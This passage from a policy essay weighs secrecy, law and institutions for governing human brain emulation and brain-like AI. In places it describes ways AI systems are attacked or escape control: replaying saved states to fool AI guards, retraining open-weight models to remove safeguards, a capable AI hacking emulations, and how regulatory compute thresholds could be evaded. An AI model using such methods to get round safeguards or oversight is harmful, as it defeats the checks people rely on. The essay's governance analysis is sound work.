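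Defenders can use the same systems. An owner can search its own code for flaws before anyone else sees it, and usually knows the code better than an attacker does. AI could also make it much less work to prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. Engineers have done this for very few programs because it takes so much labor. The proof for the seL4 kernel took about twenty person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code. In the long run, AI might help defenders more than attackers, because defenders can remove a flaw permanently while an attacker has to keep finding new ones.

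For now, defenders have to install every important repair, while an attacker needs only one flaw they have missed. AI also doesn't replace the old hardware that worried Eckersley. He warned too that attackers might fool AI guards much as a confidence trickster fools a receptionist. This problem would be even worse for emulated guards, because thieves who stole a copy of a guard could try a thousand lies on her, restoring the same saved state each time, and then use the one that worked to fool the original.

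The order in which the technologies arrive has changed too, because capable AI has come before emulation. The first emulations may therefore face much stronger attackers than people expected in 2013. The forum post, which is only speculation by science-fiction enthusiasts, assumes that other AI comes long before emulation and suggests that a highly competent AI would probably find it relatively easy to hack or enslave an emulated person.

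All this weakens the case for openness but doesn't refute it, because human emulation is probably decades away and computers may be secure by then. But a group can wait to see whether they are before it publishes, and it can't take back research it has already published. That favours caution about the most dangerous results, though waiting also deprives outside scientists of a chance to find mistakes.

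### One sealed project

Under the opposite policy, one large, well-funded project does all the difficult research in secret and publishes nothing until it has a human emulation. If nothing leaked, AI developers couldn't train the project's partial brain models into something dangerous, and the careful group would have its lead.

In his 2026 case against emulation research, Benson-Tilsen finds this plan implausible. A human emulation would be far more complex than anything people have built, so the project would probably last many years. He thinks methods, tools and confidence that something can be done tend to spread as staff move between employers. Ideas also spread when outsiders learn just enough to start looking for the same result, as Sequoyah did.

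Suppose the project employs 1,000 people for twenty years and 5% of them leave each year, producing 1,000 former employees. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing on something important, the chance of at least one leak is about 63%. Good pay and loyalty could lower that figure, and hostile spies could raise it.

The project would also need outside science, because brain emulation requires microscopes, chemistry, genetics, computing and several kinds of neuroscience. An isolated team could read what others published, but it couldn't describe its own problem to outsiders who might already have solved it. Benson-Tilsen similarly thinks an isolated group is unlikely to learn enough to solve AI alignment alone.

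Recruitment could also expose a secret project. The field is so small that if a project hired 200 of its specialists, others would notice their absence from conferences. Rivals might guess what was happening and start their own projects.

Imperfect secrecy can still be useful. If the project's final method leaked a month before it finished, rivals would still need time to scan a brain and find enough computers. In a race to build full emulations, a delay of a year or two could matter a lot. Secrecy is less useful for preventing brain-like AI, because a good model of how the cortex learns could be dangerous even if it leaked ten years before anyone emulated a person.

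A secret project is also hard to supervise. Outsiders can't tell whether its leaders are keeping their promises or have misunderstood their own results. If the project succeeded, thousands of copies might already be at work before the public learned about emulation. A few outside inspectors with full access could reduce these problems, but each of them could also leak the project's secrets.

### Copying without understanding

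Benson-Tilsen also considers a stricter plan, which he calls "copy only". The project would avoid finding out how the brain works, so it wouldn't look for general learning methods, write short descriptions of what a circuit does or build highly accurate models of small pieces of the brain. If it failed to copy a whole brain, it would close and share nothing.

The plan is consistent in principle, but the team would have to study pieces of brain to make its model small enough to run, and it would be tempted to fill gaps in its data by training. Benson-Tilsen expects any copy-only project with a chance of success to end up doing what it had promised to avoid.

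Testing causes the same difficulty. If the first whole-brain model produced something like a seizure, the team would want to run one region by itself to find the fault, which would give them a working partial emulation. Banning such tests would make the project less likely to leak something dangerous but more likely to run a damaged copy of a person.

The promise to close after a failure would be hard to keep. After twenty years and $10 billion, the investors would own scanners, software and brain models that AI companies might want to buy. The managers could tell themselves they were one year from success, and a bankruptcy court might order a sale. The founders could make the promise more credible by giving an outside body the power to destroy the files, but they would need to do this before anyone knew what the files were worth.

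Copying a brain while understanding little of how it works is still safer than studying how it learns and publishing the results. A team could refuse to investigate learning rules when it didn't need to and delete test models after use. These habits would take little effort, even though the full version of the plan is probably impossible.

### The atomic bomb and open-weight models

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the usual example of a large secret project that succeeded. It employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of whom didn't know what they were making, and the public learned of it only when the United States bombed Hiroshima.

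The United States was much less successful at keeping its atomic bomb project secret from the Soviet Union. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a bomb project. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, later gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed the American design.

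Even with this description, the Soviet Union took four years to build a bomb, partly because it had to find uranium and build reactors. The comparison with stealing a finished emulation fails most badly here, because the thief would already have the working product and would need only computers, which companies sell openly.

The Manhattan Project also had advantages that an emulation project would lack. Scientists had already published the discovery of fission, and the project needed only about three years to turn it into a weapon. Its staff accepted wartime censorship. Emulation researchers would probably have to keep their work secret for decades in peacetime, with some of the basic science still to be done. An incomplete emulation may also contain the part that an AI developer wants, whereas an incomplete bomb design can't destroy anything.

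Open-weight AI models are a better guide to what happens once a file is shared. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a developer that releases them lets anyone run the model on their own computers. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA language models to approved researchers, and within about two weeks someone had posted them publicly. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but many people had already downloaded them. Developers can't recall weights once they are released, and users have repeatedly retrained open-weight models to remove their safeguards.

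A leaked emulation would be as hard to recall as the leaked LLaMA models, and anyone with a copy could edit it. But the LLaMA files were only a little over 200 gigabytes, and people could soon run the smaller models on laptops. A level 4 emulation would be tens of thousands of times larger and might need a data centre to run. This could keep the number of users small for some years, even if the file were public. More people could run it as computers improved or if somebody found a simpler brain model.

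Releasing a model also differs from publishing the method for making one. A company can release a model's weights while keeping its training data and methods secret. Eckersley and Sandberg recommend something closer to the reverse, with open methods and software. An outsider would then still have to find a volunteer and scan a brain. An emulation might also be a person who could suffer in a thief's hands, which is a reason not to release one even if it posed no danger to anyone else.

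Researchers outside the large companies use open-weight models to study how AI works and to test ways of making it safer. Brain modellers would lose similar help from outsiders if every group kept its models to itself.

### What is worth guarding

Finished emulations need the most careful guarding because a thief can use them immediately and nobody can recall them. The owner can encrypt the stored file and divide the key among five people, so that any three can unlock it but no single thief or dissatisfied employee can. Eckersley discussed a similar arrangement for shutting down military drones and noted that attackers could steal the keys. Encryption protects a stored emulation better than a running one, because computers usually have to decrypt data to work on it. The owner should therefore run as few copies as possible, on computers disconnected from the internet, and keep the rest encrypted.

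Scans of people need the same protection, possibly for decades. Destroying a scan after building an emulation from it would leave thieves less to steal, but the owner would lose the chance to correct mistakes in the emulation later.

The most useful research result to withhold is an accurate account of how the human cortex learns, if anyone finds one. Benson-Tilsen says people currently have a kind of "security-through-obscurity" because nobody understands the brain's learning methods well enough to copy them. Researchers could publish how well a model of the cortex performed on agreed tests while letting only a few outside scientists examine its learning rule. Withholding the rule would make errors harder to find, and it would be pointless if another laboratory was about to publish the same rule.

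There is little point in guarding what is already public, such as the MICrONS data and the thousands of papers on the mouse cortex. Releasing a general program for simulating neurons would reveal little, because several are already free to download, but a version containing the learning rule or the settings for a human brain would be worth protecting.

An employer can't keep its staff's general skills secret, and it would be unreasonable to try. It can limit how many people see the complete model, and pay those people enough that few want to leave. Scanning machines are too large and too widely sold to be secret, but their size makes them easy to count, which could help governments control who uses them.

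The owner of a working human emulation could not keep its existence secret for long after starting to use it commercially. The owner could still withhold some technical details, particularly which features of the brain the emulation leaves out. Those details would save a rival years of failed experiments and show AI developers how to make the model cheaper to train.

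## Laws and institutions that could reduce the risk

Good security can keep thieves from stealing a brain model, but restraining a reckless owner requires someone with power over that owner, such as a funder, a regulator, a court or another government. Lawmakers wrote most of today's rules for language models, medical devices and brain-recording headsets, and it is far from clear how those rules would apply to an emulated person.

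### One emulation under the EU AI Act

Suppose a company in Dublin scans the brain of a chip designer who has just died. It builds an emulation by copying the connections between her neurons and inferring each neuron's behavior from its appearance. It then runs the emulation at human speed on its own computers for a year.

The European Union's AI Act has rules for AI systems and further rules for general-purpose AI models. Under Article 3, an AI system is machine-based, works with some autonomy, and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as content or decisions. It may adapt after deployment but doesn't have to. The emulated designer runs on a machine, works without constant instructions, and turns a customer's request into a circuit, so on a plain reading she is an AI system.

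The company's lawyers might dispute the word "infers". Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025) explains that the European Commission takes it to refer mainly to how people build a system, using techniques such as machine learning or encoded logic. A company that copied a brain could say it used neither. But Orrick adds that inference broadly means producing outputs without being bound only by rules that people wrote, and nobody wrote the rules that the designer's brain follows. The exclusions listed in Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission adopted guidelines defining Artificial Intelligence systems* cover things like basic data processing and simple prediction, which are nothing like a working human mind. A court would probably decide that the emulated designer is an AI system.

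She also seems to fit the definition of a general-purpose model, which must display "significant generality" and perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, since she can design chips, write a letter of complaint and learn bookkeeping. However, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally treat a model as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10²³ operations to train it and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The company didn't train the designer at all, so she doesn't meet this test. She could still qualify, because the guidelines allow exceptions for unusually capable models below the threshold, but someone would first have to notice her and argue for an exception.

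The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Their providers must evaluate them, report serious incidents and protect them from hackers. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. An emulation at level 4 of the 2008 roadmap needs about 10¹⁸ operations a second, and a year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds:

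10¹⁸ × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 3 × 10²⁵

The designer's year of work therefore takes three times as many operations as the threshold, but they don't count because they aren't training. Ten thousand copies of her could work for a year and the count would still be zero. The Commission can also classify a model by decision if its capabilities or impact are great enough, however much computation its training used. This power would be enough to deal with the designer if the Commission knew that she existed.

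The answer changes if the company filled gaps in its data with machine learning. Recital 111 of the Act counts computation used to improve a model before its release, so trial runs that adjusted parameters the designer didn't know would probably count as training. At 10¹⁸ operations a second, 28 hours of these runs would pass the first threshold and 116 days would pass the second. The Act would therefore apply more readily to a heavily trained brain model, which is also less likely to have kept the original person's values. This is a lucky coincidence, and it wouldn't help if a reckless company set a faithful copy to work on AI.

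### Research, private use and small edits

The Act's exemptions may matter more than its definitions. EduVerse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the text as amended in July 2026. The Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a system goes on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. It also doesn't apply to systems developed and used only for scientific research, or only for military, defence or national security purposes. It wouldn't cover a secret government emulation project.

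The Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use, so the Dublin company couldn't avoid it by keeping the designer in-house. But the rules for general-purpose models are narrower. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), those rules don't apply to a model that a provider builds into its own system if the provider uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others, the model doesn't affect people's rights, and it poses no systemic risk. A thousand emulated researchers working privately on a company's next AI might appear to meet all three conditions until something went wrong.

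Edits to an emulation could also escape notice. According to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, somebody who modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties if the change significantly affects what the model can do or the risk it poses. The usual sign is that the change took more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a brain that nobody trained, that threshold is zero, so any retraining would exceed it. But a customer who made an emulated designer less cautious by directly changing a few thousand numbers might do no training, even though the edit could matter far more than months of extra lessons.

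### US state laws on frontier AI

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, also defines the models it covers by their training. It applies to developers of "foundation models" trained on a broad data set with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The Dublin company could move to San Francisco and meet none of these conditions, because it trained nothing, used no broad data set, and might have very little revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has the same training threshold.

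California law requires large developers to assess whether their own internal use of a frontier AI model could cause a catastrophe, and to send the state summaries of these assessments. If lawmakers extended this duty to emulations, it would apply to a company even if it never sold their work.

These laws might still apply to whatever the emulated researchers build. An ordinary language model trained with 10²⁷ operations would be above every threshold, even if a thousand copies of one engineer designed it. But if Salamon is right that emulated researchers would rely more on theory and less on brute force, their AI could be very capable and still use too little computation in training to reach the thresholds.

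Brain-like AI might be easier to catch. A model that learned as slowly as a person would need about 6 × 10²⁶ operations (twenty simulated years at 10¹⁸ operations a second), which is above both the European and American thresholds. But a developer who ran the same learning method with a hundredth of the computation would fall below both.

### Rules on neurotechnology and brain data

In 2024 Colorado and California added neural data to the sensitive information that their privacy laws protect. Both states define it as information from measuring the activity of a person's nervous system. That covers brain waves recorded by a headset, and it would cover many of the living-brain recordings that emulation researchers need. But an electron microscope images the structure of dead tissue, so a complete scan of the designer's brain might not count as neural data. The EU's data protection regulation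 doesn't cover the dead, though member states can make their own rules for them. Chile went further in 2021, when it amended its constitution to require that the law protect brain activity and the information drawn from it, but this might not cover a scan of a preserved brain, which has no activity.

In November 2025, the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. Under it, governments should protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, and take special care over children and over employers who monitor workers' brains. It mainly covers devices that record or alter a living nervous system. A 2019 recommendation from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, is also voluntary, but its definition of neurotechnology includes devices that "emulate" neural systems.

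Privacy laws protect the person whose brain a company records, but an accident with misaligned AI would mostly harm other people. A company could get full consent from a thousand volunteers, store their recordings securely, and use them to train a dangerous brain-like AI without breaking these laws. The emulation field has some rules of its own, such as the Carboncopies Foundation's *Ethics Framework*, which commits the foundation to rigorous attention to human dignity and scientific integrity, but the foundation can't punish a laboratory that ignores the framework.

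### Measures that could fill the gaps

| Measure | Step towards an accident that it could block | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Funding protective research first | Dangerous methods arrive before anyone can use them safely | Governments, charities and investors |
| Licensing laboratories and scans | A reckless group gets a scan or a working emulation | National regulators |
| Choosing and preparing the people scanned | Emulations go along with a bad decision | The project, as a condition of its licence |
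| Testing on animals first | A group relies on an inaccurate human copy | Regulators and ethics committees |
| Limiting computing power | Emulated researchers outrun their supervisors | Governments, through chip makers and data centres |
| Protecting emulations by law | Owners edit away human values or select against them | Courts and independent inspectors |
| International agreement | Fear of a rival makes a careful group hurry | Governments, through joint inspectors |

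Differential development means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones. It is the only one of these measures that needs no new law. In a field of fewer than 500 specialists, a funder with $50 million could change what most of them work on.

But funders disagree about what counts as protective. *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (Rao, 2024) presents faster emulation as a protective technology, while Benson-Tilsen thinks research aimed at it would do more harm than good. Both sides could support research on securing the computers that hold brain scans, or on detecting changes in an emulation's values, since neither would teach AI developers much about how the brain learns. Research on the cortex's learning rule is the obvious work to leave until last. Benson-Tilsen and Byrnes disagree about mapping the brain's wiring, which falls somewhere in between.

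A funder can refuse to pay for dangerous research but can't stop others from paying for it. Flourish's $500 million is a hundred times what the Foresight Institute offers in research grants each year. A careful charity could spend its whole budget on protective work while a company paid for the dangerous results the charity had declined to fund. Research on governance would be much cheaper. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident that such research could be important, but knows of nobody working full time on whether people should pursue emulation at all.

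### Licences for laboratories and scans

Britain's treatment of embryo research is a useful model. Since 1990, British scientists have needed a licence for each project on human embryos, and the original law made it a crime to keep an embryo growing in the laboratory for more than 14 days. Inspectors can check whether a laboratory has kept to that limit even though philosophers still disagree about what an embryo is.

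A regulator could look for limits on emulation that are just as easy to check. One licence might allow a laboratory to image a whole human brain, another to store the scan, and a third to run one copy for a hundred subjective hours on a computer with no outside connection. The laboratory would have to publish its results or show them to inspectors before it could run ten copies, or run one for a year. Scanning would be the easiest stage to police, because imaging a human brain takes thousands of electron microscopes. Once a working file exists, regulators would also have to license running emulations, since anyone who had copied the file would no longer need a scanner.

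A group could build a dangerous brain-like AI from a small piece of mouse cortex without scanning a person, so rules on human brain scans would not be enough. A regulator could try to license every project that helps people reproduce the parts of the brain responsible for human intelligence, which is roughly how Benson-Tilsen defines emulation research. But nobody can reliably tell in advance which findings will help. A licence only for openly declared emulation projects would leave most brain scientists alone, and Benson-Tilsen thinks ordinary neuroscience is fairly unlikely to produce dangerous partial emulations any time soon. However, this narrower licence would give a reckless laboratory a reason to call its work ordinary neuroscience.

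Licensing could also create false confidence. A regulator can check whether a laboratory's managers are honest and its computers secure, but honest people can still publish something that others misuse. Benson-Tilsen is skeptical of letting good people do dangerous research, because he thinks well-intentioned AI safety researchers have already helped speed up AI.

### Choosing and preparing the people to be emulated

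Besides choosing candidates in advance, Salamon would use mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules that give people good reasons to behave well. For example, a project could promise its emulated engineers that if one of them objects to an order, an outside trustee will keep a copy of her, and managers can't restore an earlier version of her until the trustee has heard the objection. Engineers would then have more reason to speak up than if they expected their managers to erase them. The project could test these arrangements on ordinary employees for years before it scanned anyone.

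A licence could require all this, but a group that steals or buys an emulation can ignore promises that somebody else made to the emulation. Screening also assumes that each emulation is a copy of one person. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes an imaginary company that builds an emulation called Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers, setting many of her unknown parameters to the average across all of them. Emma can barely think at first, and the company spends millions of subjective years adjusting her until she can. Every volunteer might be kind and sensible, but that would be very weak evidence about Emma's character, because the averages don't describe any actual person and she has been adjusted so much since.

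### Testing on animals first

A regulator could refuse to license any human emulation until the applicant had emulated mice well enough to predict how they learn. Because scanning kills the mouse, the laboratory couldn't compare an emulation with the same animal. It could instead emulate several mice from a genetically uniform strain, train the emulations and their living relatives in the same maze for a subjective month, and compare the spread of results. This would test whether the emulations reproduce the slow changes in the brain that today's models mostly leave out.

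The emulated mice might suffer. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes a principle of analogy, under which a laboratory would treat an emulated mouse with the care it owes a real one until somebody shows that the emulation can't feel anything. The committees that review animal experiments could also review experiments on emulations, although they would need new rules for an animal that a researcher can copy a thousand times.

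Success with mice would be reassuring about the method, but it couldn't show whether the method preserves a person's honesty or her concern for strangers. In Bradley and Saad's fictional story, the company emulates flies, mice and rhesus monkeys before it tries a human, and the human emulation, Emma, still starts out confused and fragmented. Each success with an animal would also give AI developers a better piece of emulated cortex to experiment with, so the regulator might have to restrict what laboratories could publish about the animals that passed.

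### Limits on computing power

Limits on computing power could slow a reckless group even after it had a working emulation. If one emulation needs 10,000 or more AI chips, a government can find most of the organisations able to run one by asking chip makers and data centres for their customer lists.

A limit on computing would have to cover running emulations as well as training. Operations per second would be a poor measure, because nobody knows how many an emulation needs, and a more efficient model would allow more emulated workers under the same limit. A regulator could instead limit how many subjective years a company's emulations live through each calendar year, which is closer to what human supervisors have to keep up with. By one estimate, emulations running on a million H100 chips would do 125 to 500 subjective years of work per calendar year. The regulator might begin with a limit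 of ten subjective years per calendar year.

Regulating emulation by controlling computer chips requires honest records, because a building full of emulations would look much like one full of language models from outside. The largest AI companies already own far more chips than a first emulation would need, and use them legitimately. A limit on total chips strict enough to prevent emulation would therefore shut down much of the AI industry, while a looser limit would depend on inspectors being able to tell what the chips were doing. A limit would also become less effective over time, as better chips and simpler brain models allowed smaller companies to run emulations.

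### Protecting emulations against forced copying and editing

Current law would almost certainly treat an emulation as software. Gizmodo points out that a successful human emulation could be a "non-person" without legal rights, whose owner could make destructive edits. The law restricts experiments on living people, and neuroscientists get around this partly by studying substitutes such as lab-grown brain tissue. *Human Brain Surrogates Research* warns that if the substitutes become too good, they may deserve some of the same legal respect as people. An accurate emulation would be the most extreme case of such a substitute.

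Rights for emulations would also make an accident less likely. If an owner needed an emulated designer's consent for every edit and copy, it couldn't try a million changes to her brain and keep whatever raised her output. If it also had to keep every copy running, or at least stored, it would be more cautious about making ten thousand. A right to refuse dangerous work without being restored to an earlier state would prevent her managers from erasing the objections they most need to hear.

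Courts would have to decide what the rights meant. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg describes an emulation who risks her life, is destroyed, and returns from a backup without her latest memories. He calls this a partial death that doesn't seem as bad as an ordinary one. A court would have to decide whether whoever destroyed her had killed someone, injured her or damaged a file. Gizmodo also raises the question of whether an emulation has a right to live in real time. If an emulation's owner ran her a thousand times slower than everyone else, she would lose touch with her family within a day of her own time.

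Bradley and Saad's main concern is that protecting emulations can conflict with making them safe. In their example, a company tests an emulation named Emma before releasing her. It repeatedly deceives her into thinking she has escaped, to see what she does. It also watches her thoughts, erases her memories and deletes copies of her that make bad choices. Any of this would seriously wrong a human, but without these measures the company would know much less about whether Emma was dangerous. Bradley and Saad list ten such wrongs, including confinement, brainwashing and exploitation, and argue that a company would have to avoid or justify all of them.

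The problem remains even if we are uncertain whether emulations are conscious. Bradley and Saad think it would be reasonable to give an emulation at least a 50% chance of being conscious and having moral interests, and unreasonable to give less than a 1% chance that its interests matter as much as a person's. They note that even 1% is far above the risk of harm we allow airlines to impose on passengers. They conclude that people should delay creating such systems until they have resolved these problems.

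Consent might help more with a copy of one person than with Emma, who couldn't consent to the process that made her able to consent. The chip designer could spend a year before her death discussing which tests she would accept, and her emulation would remember those discussions. But an emulation who found the tests unbearable might reasonably say that the dead woman had no right to volunteer her. To deal with this, a law could allow observation and confinement with prior consent, ban edits that serve only to raise output, and let an independent inspector end a test that went too far.

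An inspector would need to speak to emulations in private, because an owner who controls everything they see and hear can also stop them from calling the police. The inspector still couldn't reach copies kept secret. Bradley and Saad consider giving a company a welfare officer, but point out that the officer couldn't protect copies that customers ran in countries where emulations had no rights.

Protecting emulations too much also creates risks. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, examine what could happen if people mass-produce digital minds with very strong claims to resources and influence. If every emulation had a vote, a company could sway an election by running a million copies of a loyal employee shortly beforehand. Lawmakers could avoid this by protecting emulations from editing and deletion long before giving them votes, or by dividing one vote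 among all the copies of a person.

### International agreement with inspection

An international agreement could reassure a government that fears a foreign rival in a way that a national law can't, but only if each side can check that the others are keeping it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret germ weapons programme for years after signing it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, inspectors visit factories and have watched governments destroy their declared stockpiles.

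Inspectors could count brain scanners and visit large data centres fairly easily. Checking what the chips in a data centre were running would be much harder, and companies would object that inspectors might see their secrets. If inspectors need six months to find a violation, a treaty can still work well enough against a weapon that takes five years to build. But a group running emulations at a thousand times human speed would get 500 subjective years of work done in those six months. Inspectors would therefore have to catch a violation before the first human emulation ran, while the group was still buying microscopes and slicing tissue. Governments might also find it easier to agree while nobody is ahead, since a country that already had emulations would be giving up an advantage.

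The two agreements of September 2026 fall well short of this, and neither lets anyone inspect a laboratory. The Associated Press reported that six technology companies had signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. If one of them began emulating people, its auditor could look into it, but the accord wouldn't cover a brain-emulation start-up that hadn't signed. According to Axios, the United States and China also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue. Officials could raise emulation in the dialogue, and the channel might stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack.

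### Whether it is too early, and whether the rules could work

One objection is that any law on emulation written now would be guesswork, which is largely true of technical limits. The most popular levels of detail in the 2008 roadmap differ by a factor of ten million in the computing power they need, so a limit set today might ban harmless models or permit thousands of emulated workers. A poorly targeted law could also obstruct medical research unrelated to emulation.

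But waiting can be just as bad. In Bradley and Saad's story, catastrophes in the late 2030s lead governments to ban AI systems more advanced than the leading model of 2030. In 2080, emulation research goes ahead legally because it doesn't exceed that model on the relevant benchmarks. By then there is an industry with customers, supporters and a reassuring public image. The social scientist David Collingridge wrote in 1980 that a technology is easiest to control before anyone knows what it will do, and that by the time they know, it is hard to change.

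Lawmakers could start with simple rules that don't depend on knowing how much computing an emulation takes, such as requiring consent for a whole-brain scan and secure storage of the scan data. They could also write the law to cover private use and to count a model's capabilities however its makers produced them. Stricter rules could take effect automatically when somebody emulates a mouse. EU law already lets the European Commission change computing thresholds as technology develops, without a new act.

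Strict rules might push the work to more permissive countries. Programmers and files can move in a day, though a laboratory with thousands of microscopes would take much longer. Bradley and Saad list large brain research projects backed by Australia, China, the European Union, Japan, South Korea and the United States, so an agreement among a few governments would cover much of the field's public funding. Researchers also don't always move to where the rules are weakest. In 2001, when it was unclear what the US government would fund, the stem-cell scientist Roger Pedersen left California for Cambridge, where his work required a licence but had clear legal and financial support. A country that offered emulation researchers good laboratories and firm rules might attract the careful ones. Reckless researchers could still go elsewhere, and if they were only slightly behind, slowing the careful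 group could let the reckless ones overtake it.

Theory is the hardest work to police. A researcher at home can download the MICrONS data and a free brain simulator such as NEST, and spend five years trying to work out how the cortex learns. No inspector would find her without watching everybody's computers, which would do more damage than most people would accept. This matters less for full emulation, because she would still need a scan and a large data centre to run anyone, but it matters a great deal for brain-like AI, where one good idea could be enough for a company that already has the chips. Her colleagues, her funder and the editor who receives her paper are best placed to notice, and any of them could ask her to discuss the risks with somebody before she publishes.
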